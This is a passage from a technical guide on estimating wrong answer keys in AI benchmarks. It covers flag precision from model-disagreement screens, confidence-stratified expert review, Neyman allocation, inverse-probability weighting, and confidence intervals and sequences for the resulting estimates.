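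The curve was wrong in the other direction on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Only 0.8% of its labels are wrong, yet about half of the images flagged by the strictest screens had wrong labels (7 of 13 in one case). The average error was 10.1 points. Guo's explanation is that good programs almost never fail on a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, so wrong labels account for much of the remaining failures. The same should be true of an easy written benchmark that strong models have nearly mastered.

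The closest test to a language benchmark used VQA v2, which has no verified list of wrong keys. Guo instead counted official answers that fewer than half of the ten people who answered the question had given. These disputed answers made up 19% of all questions, typically 44% of those that one model failed, and 66% of those that all six models failed. The ImageNet curve predicted these shares with an average error of 1.6 percentage points. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, so these results are better evidence about ambiguity than about key errors.

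Guo recommends refitting the curve on a checked sample of flagged items before using it on a new benchmark. The general pattern, that stricter screens give higher rates, is more reliable than the exact numbers, but it can appear to reverse when different teams do the reviewing. On SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain's stricter screen gave 35% and OpenAI's gave 59.4%, partly because the two teams judged items differently.

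### Benchmarks made of questions that models failed

Some benchmarks screen questions before including them. Humanity's Last Exam tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if any model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). This keeps the benchmark hard, but it also favours questions with wrong keys, because a model that gives the right answer to one is marked wrong.

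Suppose contributors propose 10,000 questions and 4% of them, or 400, have wrong keys. The models fail 2,000 questions, including 380 of those 400.

θ = 4% × 95% / 20% = 19%

Of the proposed questions, 96% were sound, but almost a fifth of the questions in the finished benchmark have wrong keys. A later audit that reviews only a new model's failures on this benchmark would probably find an even higher rate of wrong keys, because it would screen the questions a second time.

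ImageNet-Hard shows the effect in a published benchmark. Its makers kept images that a program called CLIP failed to recognise in any of 324 zoomed crops. They then removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet. Guo checked those images against the relabelling and found that 32% had no correct answer among the accepted ones.

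Checking questions after the screen can prevent this. AdVQA consists of questions about pictures that people wrote to fool a model. Its makers had other people check that each question could be answered from the picture, and kept a question only if at least two of them judged it valid. Its rate of disputed answers is 10.5%, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Guo expected the opposite and suggests that the validity check explains the difference. ImageNet-A's makers also had people select clear pictures after the screen. Judging by one annotator's labels for a sample of 200, 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole.

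Verification can make a benchmark much smaller. Of the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 programs failed on, both relabellings confirmed just 444 as showing only the labelled object. The 36 programs not used to select these images averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 and 44% on the 444. The verified images were still hard for these programs, which averaged 79% on ImageNet as a whole, but much of the original difficulty came from wrong or incomplete labels.

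### Two audits that did not extrapolate

Flag precision is easy to mistake for the error rate of the whole benchmark. In the cybersecurity audit, an AI model with access to authoritative security sources checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions:

- The key was wrong on 238 (23.8%).
- The key was right on 653 (65.4%).
- Both the key and the models' answer were wrong on 16 (1.6%).
- The evidence did not settle the other 91 (9.1%).

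Human reviewers agreed with the AI on 46 of 50 sampled verdicts, so the AI's mistakes are a smaller concern here than how the screen selected the questions.

Berriche and colleagues describe 23.8% as the precision of their flags and decline to extrapolate it to the full benchmarks. Applying it to all 48,662 questions would give about 11,600 wrong keys. The audit found 238, or 254 counting those where both answers were wrong, which is about 0.5% of the questions. That is roughly the minimum, because nobody checked the 47,522 questions without a flag. If 1% of those had wrong keys, that would add 475, nearly twice as many as the audit found.

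The 23.8% may not apply to each of the eight benchmarks either. Two of them, AthenaBench and SecEval, account for 89% of the flags, and another, CyberMetric, has none. SecEval has 927 questions with more than one correct option, and eight of the models named only one option on 10% to 33% of these questions. If half the models named the same single option, the rule would flag the question even though the key was right. This may explain some of the 653 false alarms.

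Yue and Vance's audit of MMLU used a similar rule, but flagged a question only when all 12 models gave the same non-key answer. The key was wrong on all 63 questions they settled. The precision of this kind of screen can therefore range from about a quarter to 100%.

Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, did not review the disagreements they found. They ran three models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the readable answers chose the same option, which differed from the key. They call these questions "candidates" for label errors and say that human review is needed to calculate an error rate from them.

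Agreement between models isn't enough to show that the key is wrong. In the researchers' own data, when two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Wrong keys could produce some of this agreement, but so could models that make the same mistakes.

The number of candidates also depends on how the program handles answers it can't read. Degtiarev and colleagues leave these answers out of the vote, so 17 of the 134 flags are based on two models' answers instead of three. An earlier version of their program, which sometimes filled in the key's answer in place of a model's own, found only 12 candidates.

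If the MMStar flags were as precise as those in the cybersecurity audit, about 32 of the 134 keys would be wrong, or 2.1% of the benchmark. If they were as precise as the MMLU flags, all 134 would be wrong, or 8.9%. Both figures exclude any wrong keys among the other 1,366 questions.

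## Stratifying the disagreements by model confidence

Instead of using a screen, auditors can sort all the disagreements into groups, or strata, by the model's confidence and send a random sample from every stratum to the experts. If the strata have different false shares, this gives a more precise estimate than a random sample of the same size drawn from all the disagreements.

### Why confidence helps to predict who is right

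Take a yes/no question, where either the model or the key must be right if they disagree. Write c for the chance that the model's answer is right and e for the chance that the key is wrong. They disagree if the model is right and the key is wrong, which has probability ce, or if the model is wrong and the key is right, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − e). Given a disagreement, the chance that the model is right is therefore:

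ce / (ce + (1 − c)(1 − e))

This assumes that the model is no more or less likely to make a mistake when the key is wrong.

| Chance that the model's answer is right (c) | Model right in a disagreement, if 5% of keys are wrong | If 1% of keys are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 1% |
| 90% | 32% | 8% |
| 99% | 84% | 50% |

A model that is right 90% of the time is still wrong in most of its disagreements with a good answer key. The difference between 90% and 99% accuracy matters much more than the difference between 60% and 90%, so the most confident answers are worth separating from other confident ones.

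### Where the confidence comes from

Language models write in short pieces of text called tokens and give each possible next token a probability. If the answer is a single token, such as a letter, its probability can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, or when the developer doesn't release the probabilities, auditors can run the model several times and use the share of runs that give the same answer. A model may repeat the same mistake in every run, so an answer that appears in ten runs out of ten can still be wrong.

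Votes across several models are a third source, and they work better when stronger models' votes count for more. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used answers from 114 models to rank items from seven benchmarks by how likely their labels were to be wrong. Among the top 200 items, 73.5% had wrong labels when the ranking counted all models equally, and 91.5% when it counted only the ten best. When the ranking used a statistical model that compared each item's answers with the models' abilities, the figure was 95%. An AI system judged which labels were wrong, so these percentages may be somewhat too high.

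Auditors can also ask a model to state its confidence, but models tend to overstate it. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which tests language models on checking company accounts, warns that the most overconfident models dominate a simple average.

### How often confident models were right

The most direct evidence comes from *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025), which used four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark with yes-or-no labels for whether a text is factually consistent with its source. The team drew 160 examples from each dataset and had GPT-4 and PaLM2 label them using four differently worded prompts. They averaged the token probabilities to get one answer and one confidence score for each example.

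Two of the researchers then acted as the experts. They reviewed every example where the models disagreed with the original label, whatever the models' confidence, without seeing either label. They labelled the examples separately, then discussed the ones they disagreed on.

| Dataset | Type of text | Models disagreed with the label | Label found wrong | Wrong labels among disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
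| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column is the fourth column divided by the third. Because there are only two possible labels, the models are right whenever they disagree with a wrong label, so the column also gives the share of their apparent failures that were correct answers. It is approximate because the experts labelled 222 examples, while the percentages imply only 182 disagreements.

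The experts sided with the models more often as the models' confidence rose. When confidence was above 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The team also found wrong labels among the lower-confidence disagreements, but only because it had reviewed them all.

The size of the effect depends on the model. When Nahum and colleagues repeated the analysis for individual models, the trend was clear for Llama 3 and flatter for Mistral. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries rated from 1 to 5, treating crowd workers' ratings as the key and experts' ratings as the truth. Where the models and the crowd differed by more than one point, the models were more often closer to the experts, even at low confidence, and increasingly so as confidence rose. These models are old and the samples are small, so an auditor can expect a trend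 in the same direction in a new audit but should measure the percentages again.

### Faulty questions lower a model's confidence

A wrong key doesn't make a question harder to answer, but a badly written question can leave the model unsure what to answer. Zhai and colleagues tested this on Humanity's Last Exam by comparing models' stated confidence before and after experts repaired faulty questions. Every model's average confidence on these questions rose, by 1.83 to 11.08 percentage points. Average confidence hardly changed across the whole benchmark, where most questions stayed the same.

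Disagreements with high confidence should therefore contain relatively more wrong keys, and those with low confidence relatively more defective items. The item response audit found a similar pattern, with ambiguous items mostly towards the bottom of its list of suspects. But low confidence isn't enough to identify a defective item, because the rise in confidence is small and low confidence can also mean that a question is hard.

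The same experiment shows that faulty items can make a model look more overconfident than it is when its confidence is checked against the key under audit. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. On the items whose question or answer the experts revised, GPT-5.2's calibration error (0 is perfect) fell from 63 to 28 after the revision.

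### Estimating the total from separate strata

Write D_h for the number of disagreements in stratum h, n_h for the number that experts review, and f_h for the number of those that turn out to be false failures. The stratified estimate of all false failures is:

estimated F = sum over strata of D_h × (f_h / n_h)

Multiplying each stratum's observed false share by the stratum's size and adding the results gives an estimate of the total number of false failures. We can then calculate the false share of all failures and the benchmark-wide rate from this total.

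The invented benchmark has 300 disagreements, of which 90 are false failures. Suppose the auditor sorts them by model confidence into three strata of 100, in which 60%, 24% and 6% are false failures, and has experts review 30 from each. If the experts find 18, 7 and 2 false failures, scaling each count up to its full stratum gives an estimate of 60 + 23.3 + 6.7 = 90.

Another random sample would give a slightly different answer. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the standard formula for the variance of such an estimate:

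variance = sum over strata of D_h² × (1 − n_h / D_h) × S_h² / n_h

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. S_h is the standard deviation of the yes/no verdicts in the stratum. If a share p_h of the stratum's disagreements are false failures, S_h is very close to √(p_h(1 − p_h)). It is largest when half of the disagreements are false failures and zero when all or none are. The factor in brackets, the finite-population correction, reduces the variance when experts review a large part of a stratum. The calculations below omit it for simplicity, so every standard error is somewhat too large.

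### Dividing the reviews between strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the disagreements. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more reviews to strata where the verdicts vary more:

n_h = n × (D_h × S_h) / (sum of D × S over all strata)

Here n is the total number of reviews. This division gives the smallest possible variance, but the auditor must know the standard deviations in advance.

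| Stratum | False share | Standard deviation | Proportional reviews | Neyman reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60% | 0.49 | 30 | 38 |
| Medium confidence | 24% | 0.43 | 30 | 33 |
| Low confidence | 6% | 0.24 | 30 | 19 |

With 90 reviews, the standard errors of the estimated total are:

| Design | Standard error | Reviews needed for the same precision without strata |
|---|---|---|
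| Simple random sample of all 300 | 14.5 | 90 |
| Strata, proportional allocation | 12.6 | 118 |
| Strata, Neyman allocation | 12.2 | 128 |

Stratifying by model confidence improves the estimate's precision as much as about 28 extra reviews would, and Neyman allocation adds the equivalent of about ten more. These savings are useful when experts are expensive, but the estimate of 90 is still typically off by about 12.

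The gain is limited because confidence explains only part of the variation in the verdicts. The variance of the verdicts is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 over all 300 disagreements and averages 0.16 within the strata. Stratifying removes the difference, about a quarter of the total. Confidence doesn't separate the 60 false failures among the 100 high-confidence disagreements from the other 40, so the experts still have to determine which are which.

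Real data show a similar pattern. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) grouped AI responses into strata by scores from an automatic judge, then sampled human ratings of them. Without the strata, the average squared error was 7% to 62% higher on three sets of human preferences, compared with 32% higher on the invented benchmark. The gains were larger on a test of whether the cited evidence supported an AI system's answers, where leaving out the strata more than doubled the squared error for at least ten of 19 systems.

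The benefit of unequal allocation is harder to predict. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, measured the error rates of four sets of labels to within 2 percentage points. Their version of Neyman allocation needed 603 reviews on wildlife photographs from Kenya, compared with 814 for random sampling, and 281 on news texts, compared with 293. They based their strata on the labels and other information about the records instead of a model's confidence, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

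Neyman allocation assigns more reviews to strata where the outcomes vary more, which aren't necessarily the ones where errors are most likely. If 98% of the disagreements in a stratum were false failures, a few reviews would be enough to estimate its rate. Lin and colleagues also tested a method that sampled labels in proportion to their predicted chance of being wrong. On the wildlife photographs, it usually failed to reach the target within 5,000 reviews. It did worse partly because of how it calculates its margin of error.

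### What happens when the confidence is wrong

A random sample from a stratum gives an unbiased estimate of its false share, however the auditor formed the stratum. Over many samples, the stratified estimate would average 90 even if the model's confidence were meaningless. In that case, each stratum would have a false share of about 30%, and proportional allocation would give a standard error of 14.5, the same as without strata.

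Neyman allocation can do worse than a simple random sample if the auditor relies on overconfident predictions. Suppose the auditor expects false shares of 98%, 50% and 10% in the high-, medium- and low-confidence strata, but the true shares are 60%, 24% and 6%. Because the auditor expects little variation in the high-confidence stratum, the formula gives it only 13 of the 90 reviews, with 48 for the medium stratum and 29 for the low one. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error rises to 15.6.

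Liu and colleagues saw the same thing with one of their 19 systems. The judge's scores in the top stratum were almost 1, so the formula cut that stratum's reviews from 25 to five. But people approved only 77% of those responses, and the squared error was 71.7% higher than with proportional allocation. Across the 19 systems, allocating reviews by the judge's scores reduced the error for 13 and increased it for six. Artificially raising the judge's confidence increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

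In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation. They consider Neyman allocation generally impractical because an auditor would need many reviews just to estimate the standard deviations. A small first round of reviews can provide rough estimates, but these may be far off, and using the verdicts to guide later sampling makes the margin of error harder to calculate.

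### Reviewing only the confident disagreements

Skipping a stratum biases the estimate, and reviewing more cases from the other strata can't fix that. If experts reviewed all 100 high-confidence disagreements and no others, they would find 60 false failures. Applying that 60% rate to all 300 disagreements would give 180, twice the true number. Reporting only the 60 would miss a third of the false failures, though it would be a valid minimum if the experts' verdicts were right.

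This kind of review is still useful for repairing a benchmark. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) flags a label only if two models both disagree with it and each model's answer is among its most confident. A higher confidence threshold gives better precision but lower coverage.

### Weighting items with unequal chances of selection

An auditor may want to review more of the high-confidence disagreements without ignoring the others. Suppose experts review 50 disagreements from the high-confidence stratum, 25 from the medium and 15 from the low.

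| Stratum | Disagreements | Reviewed | False failures found | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Medium confidence | 100 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Low confidence | 100 | 15 | 1 | 6.67 | 6.7 |
| **Total** | **300** | **90** | **37** | | **90.7** |

Of the 90 disagreements reviewed, 37 were false failures, a raw rate of 41%. Applying that rate to all 300 disagreements gives an estimate of 123 false failures, which is far too high because more than half of the reviews came from the stratum with the most false failures.

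Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each false failure as 1 divided by its chance of being selected. High-confidence disagreements had a 50% chance, so each false failure found among them counts as 2. Low-confidence disagreements had a 15% chance, so each false failure there counts as 6.67. The weighted total is 90.7 false failures, or 30% of the disagreements.

estimated F = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the false failures found

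With random sampling inside each stratum, the weighted estimate equals the stratified estimate. It also works when each item has its own chance of selection, such as one that rises steadily with confidence. The auditor has to record those chances when drawing the sample.

The method fails if some items have no chance of selection, and becomes imprecise if some have a very small chance. A false failure with a 1% chance of selection would count as 100 if selected, more than the true total in the invented benchmark. Lin and colleagues avoid this by mixing two sampling rules. In their error-rate tests, they spread 30% of the selection probability evenly over all unreviewed records and used their predictions to distribute the other 70%. Their estimates are unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

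### Choosing the strata

The auditor should fix the boundaries between strata before seeing any verdicts. If the false share is 60% throughout the high-confidence stratum, the three most confident disagreements in the sample will all be false failures about 22% of the time (0.6³) by chance. An auditor who noticed this and drew a new boundary below them would report a false share of 100% for the new stratum, with a standard error of zero. The estimated total might barely change, but its margin of error would be too small. An auditor who tried several boundaries and kept the one with the most striking result could also distort the total.

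Boundaries that depend only on the confidence values don't have this problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) places them so that each stratum contains the same number of responses. This also works when a model is badly calibrated, since only the order of the confidence values matters. If nearly all the values are above 95%, the boundaries fall closer together.

Having many strata makes each one hard to measure. If an auditor splits 90 reviews evenly across ten strata of 30 disagreements, each stratum gets nine. If a stratum contains two false failures, nine random reviews will miss both 48% of the time. The estimated share of false failures and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the estimate looks certain even though the auditor knows little about the stratum. With only one review in a stratum, the auditor can't estimate the variance.

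Liu and colleagues had this problem with a budget of 100 human ratings. When they divided each of four groups of tasks into ten strata, 30 of the 40 strata had only two ratings each. Using five strata per group gave a smaller error. For an audit with about 90 reviews, three to five strata should give most of the benefit and leave enough reviews in each stratum to estimate its false share.

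## Confidence intervals for a reviewed sample

Suppose experts review a simple random sample of 90 of the invented benchmark's 300 disagreements and find 27 false failures. The estimated false share is 27 / 90, or 30%, but another sample of 90 might easily have contained 22 or 33. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true share that allows for this variation between samples.

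### What a 95% interval covers

If the auditor drew many samples of 90 from the same 300 disagreements and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the actual false share. Statisticians call this percentage the coverage. It describes how often the method works, not the chance that one particular interval is right.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which 90 disagreements the auditor drew. It doesn't account for experts' mistakes, false passes among the agreements, or disagreements that could not have been selected.

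The confidence interval also leaves out errors caused by how the benchmark ran the model. Berriche and colleagues found that RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark with 30,000 questions, cut off every response at the first line break. One model, Qwen3.6, was cut off before it gave any answer. Letting it finish, and ignoring its reasoning when extracting the answer, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. A 95% interval for a score on 30,000 questions extends at most 0.6 points either side of the score.

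### Three intervals for 27 out of 90

Write p̂ for the observed share, n for the number of reviews and z for 1.96, the number of standard errors that gives 95% coverage under a normal distribution. The Wald interval is the simplest:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

For 27 out of 90, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points, and the interval is 20.5% to 39.5%.

The Wald interval uses the observed share to calculate the standard error, so it is unreliable when the share is close to 0% or 100%. If the experts find no false failures, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

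The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each possible true share, p, instead. It keeps every p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors, so its limits are the two solutions of:

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) / n

Solving this gives:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval here is 21.5% to 40.1%. We can check the lower limit by supposing the true share is 21.5%. The standard error would then be 4.3 points, and the observed 30% would be 1.96 standard errors higher.

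The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true share of false failures at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding 27 or more in 90 reviews, and its upper limit is the share at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding 27 or fewer. The resulting 95% interval is 20.8% to 40.6%.

The three methods differ more in small samples with few false failures:

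| False failures found | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 90 | 20.5% to 39.5% | 21.5% to 40.1% | 20.8% to 40.6% |
| 2 of 30 | −2.3% to 15.6% | 1.8% to 21.3% | 0.8% to 22.1% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 11.6% |

In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) calculated the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for samples of 20, averaged over all possible true shares. Average coverage was 85.1% for Wald, 95.3% for Wilson and 97.7% for Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true share, so it is usually wider than necessary.

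Wald intervals miss the true value less often with larger samples, but still more often than they should. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulated benchmarks with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative.

### From a share to a number of marks

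The auditor knows the number of disagreements and the number of items exactly, so multiplying and dividing by them adds no uncertainty. The Wilson limits become:

- **False failures:** 21.5% to 40.1% of 300, or about 65 to 120
- **Benchmark-wide false-failure rate:** 65 / 2,000 to 120 / 2,000, or 3.2% to 6.0%

These limits don't give an interval for the model's true accuracy, which also depends on the false passes.

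### Sampling a large part of a small set

The formulas so far treat the 90 disagreements as a sample from an unlimited supply. In fact there are only 300, and the experts have already settled 90 of them. The finite-population correction allows for this. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, use it to plan how many pairs of records people should check to see whether they belong to the same person. With D disagreements, the corrected standard error is:

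√(p̂(1 − p̂) / n × (D − n) / (D − 1))

The correction factor is 210 / 299, or 0.70, which makes the standard error 16% smaller. The Wald interval narrows to 22.1%–37.9%. The auditor can correct the Wilson interval by replacing n with 90 / 0.70, or about 128. This gives 22.7%–38.4%, or 68 to 115 false failures.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of reviews needed for a chosen margin of error, w:

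n = z²p(1 − p)D / (z²p(1 − p) + w²(D − 1))

The auditor has to guess p in advance. With a guess of 30%, the numbers are:

| Margin of error | Reviews needed, ignoring the correction | Reviews needed out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 | 64 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 156 |
| ±3 points | 897 | 225 |

Without the correction, a margin of 5 points would seem to need more reviews than there are disagreements.

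Exact intervals are also available for finite sets. After finding 27 false failures and 63 true ones, the auditor knows the total number of false failures is between 27 and 237. An exact method checks each possible total and discards those that would make a result like 27 in 90 too unlikely. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) provides a fast version with the smallest possible average width.

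The correction noticeably narrows the interval for Brand and Denain's review of SWE-bench Verified, which examined 40 of the 85 items that no system had solved and found 14 invalid. If the 40 were a random sample, the Wilson interval is 22% to 50% without the correction and 25% to 46% with it. Neither range reaches the 59.4% that OpenAI found in its own set of 138 items, so sampling chance in the 40 is unlikely to explain the difference.

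### Reviewing every disagreement

When n equals D, the correction factor is zero, so a review of all 300 disagreements has no sampling error for those 300, just as OpenAI's 59.4% has none for its 138 items. An interval around such a figure would have to be for some other quantity, such as the rate expected in other items.

The experts may still be wrong, and a full review of one run gives the exact count of false failures for that run only. The model might produce different disagreements if it ran again. Suppose that, for each of 100 items with wrong keys, it gives the right answer in 90% of runs. It would have 90 false failures on average, and about 95% of runs would have between 84 and 96.

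*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating error bars, warns that the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Averaging several runs per question reduces the variance of a score, but only up to a limit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits this variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from variation in the model's answers. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds here, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

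### When the experts find no false failures

If a share p of the disagreements are false failures, the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 / n, which is known as the rule of three. After 30 reviews with no false failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 10%. The table above gives slightly higher limits for 0 of 30 because two-sided intervals allow only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

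The rule ignores the finite-population correction, so its upper limit is higher than necessary for small sets. If the 30 reviews came from a stratum of 100 disagreements, the rule gives an upper limit of 10 false failures. The exact calculation gives 8, because a stratum with 9 would produce a sample with no false failures only 3.4% of the time. The same rule applies when auditors look for false passes in a sample of the agreements.

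### An interval for a stratified total

For a stratified sample, the usual 95% confidence interval is the estimated total plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error comes from the variance formula for stratified samples, which uses the false share observed in each stratum and includes the finite-population correction.

In the earlier example, experts reviewed 30 of the 100 disagreements in each stratum and found 18, 7 and 2 false failures. The estimated total has a standard error of 10.6 and an interval of 69 to 111. Dividing by the benchmark's 2,000 items gives an overall rate of 3.5% to 5.5%.

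*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) notes that this approximation works when all the samples are moderate to large. If a stratum's sample contains no false failures, the formula treats the result as if the auditor knew the whole stratum had none.

Webber's preferred method avoids this. Webber was estimating how many relevant documents a legal search had missed, which also involves adding up uncertain counts from separate groups. Applied to false failures, it works as follows:

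1. In each stratum, start with half an imaginary false failure and half an imaginary true failure, then add the experts' verdicts.
2. Use these totals to simulate how many of the unreviewed disagreements are false failures. The simulation draws a plausible false share from a beta distribution, then draws the individual verdicts using that share.
3. Add the false failures the experts found and sum over the strata.
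4. Repeat this 40,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the totals.

For the counts of 18, 7 and 2, Webber's method gives an interval of roughly 71 to 112, close to the usual one. If the experts had found no false failures in the low-confidence stratum, the method would still allow up to 6 there, while the usual formula would allow none. The effect on the total would be small here, but if the stratum had 1,000 disagreements instead of 100, the method would allow nearly 80 false failures. It was the only one of Webber's nine methods that was accurate in every condition tested.

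### This benchmark or a wider set of questions

An audit can estimate the number of false failures in this benchmark or the rate at which they would occur in new questions written the same way. To estimate the rate for new questions, the auditor treats the existing ones as a random sample from a much larger imaginary population. Miller uses this approach because a benchmark score is meant to measure a skill, and the particular questions matter less.

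The finite-population correction does not apply when estimating the share of false failures among disagreements on new questions of the same kind. If a full review finds 90 false failures among the 300 disagreements, the share is exactly 30% for this benchmark, but the Wilson interval for new questions is 25.1% to 35.4%.

That range depends on the existing questions being representative. In Yue and Vance's MMLU audit, all 63 keys were wrong, so reversing the rule of three gives a lower limit of 1 − 3/63, or about 95%, for the share of wrong keys among similar questions. The confidence interval does not account for a change of subject or screen, which is why the cybersecurity audit's 23.8% can be far below that limit.

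### Items that share an author or a template

Items written by the same person or generated from the same template often have the same fault. If 90 reviewed disagreements come from 30 templates, three from each, and every fault affects all three, the sample contains only 30 independent cases. The 27 false failures come from nine templates. The Wilson interval for 9 out of 30 is 16.7% to 47.9%, which is wider than the 21.5% to 40.1% for 27 out of 90.

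Most real groups are only partly alike. Miller gives a standard error that measures the similarity from the data:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (y_i − p̂)(y_j − p̂))

Here y is 1 for a false failure and 0 for a true one, and the sum includes every ordered pair of different items in the same group. Pairs with matching verdicts tend to increase the standard error. If verdicts within groups are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero.

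Miller calculated the effect on the scores of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the questions in a group share | Clustered SE / ordinary SE |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 3.05 |
| MGSM | The same problem in different languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 1.10 |

The formula works well only with a reasonable number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals were still too narrow in small samples. Only intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups had about the right coverage at every sample size.

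If the auditor drew 90 of the 300 disagreements individually at random, the ordinary confidence interval is valid for the 300, even if many share a template. The auditor needs an interval that accounts for clustering if they sampled whole templates or want to estimate the rate for new templates or authors.

### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

Ordinary confidence intervals are calculated as if the auditor fixed the number of reviews in advance, so they don't account for recalculating the interval after every review and stopping once it is narrow enough.

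In the low-confidence stratum, six of the 100 disagreements are false failures. Suppose an auditor starts checking the Wald interval after ten reviews and plans to stop when the margin is below 5 points. The first ten reviews have a 52% chance of containing no false failures. The interval would then have zero width, so the auditor would stop with an estimate of zero and an interval that excludes the true rate of 6%.

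Better intervals make this less extreme, but each additional check is still another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Lin and colleagues simulated audits of wildlife diversity using Bayesian intervals with a nominal level of 95.5%, checking them every 25 reviews, starting at the hundredth. With random sampling, the interval at the planned stopping point was correct in 96 of 100 audits, but only 53 audits had correct intervals at every check up to that point. An auditor who had stopped early for some other reason could have reported one of the incorrect intervals.

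A confidence sequence gives an interval after every review, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value, so the auditor can check the interval after each review and stop at any time. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops several such sequences for finite sets like the 300 disagreements.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against each possible value. To test whether 120 of the 300 disagreements are false failures, you start with an imaginary dollar and bet on each verdict at odds that would be fair if the total were 120. The fair odds change as the review proceeds. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a formula for sampling without replacement, which recalculates the share of false failures that must remain among the unreviewed cases. After 27 false failures in 90 reviews, a total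 of 120 would leave 93 among the other 210, or 44%.

If the total is 120, the bets make no money on average. Ville's inequality, which *Sequential Correct Screening and Post-Screening Inference* (2025) uses to build its own bounds, then gives the dollar at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing to $20. The auditor can therefore reject a total of 120 if the dollar grows to $20. The interval contains every total the auditor has not rejected. The guarantee holds over the whole audit because the inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20.

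### How ATLAS works

Lin and colleagues' ATLAS method combines betting with predictions about which labels are wrong. The steps below apply it to the invented benchmark's 300 disagreements.

ATLAS predicts the false share in each stratum and combines these predictions with the verdicts so far to estimate the overall share. In its error-rate tests, it started by predicting 50% in every stratum. The same start gives a first estimate of 50% for the invented benchmark, although the actual share is 30%.

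To choose a case for review, ATLAS first picks a stratum at random, with higher probabilities for large strata with uncertain verdicts, as in Neyman allocation. It then picks an unreviewed case at random from that stratum. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% for the high-, medium- and low-confidence strata.

**Correct the estimate with a weighted residual.** The residual is the expert's verdict (1 for a false failure, 0 otherwise) minus the predicted share. ATLAS weights it to allow for the stratum's size and its chance of selection:

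Z = current estimate + (unreviewed cases in the stratum / (all cases × chance of choosing the stratum)) × residual

For the low-confidence stratum, the weight is 100 / (300 × 0.2), or 1.67. A false failure there gives Z = 0.5 + 1.67 × 0.5 = 1.33, and a true failure gives −0.33. Although both values fall outside the range 0 to 1, the average of Z over all the cases that ATLAS might have drawn is exactly 30%, however poor the predictions are. Better predictions make Z vary less, so the audit needs fewer reviews.

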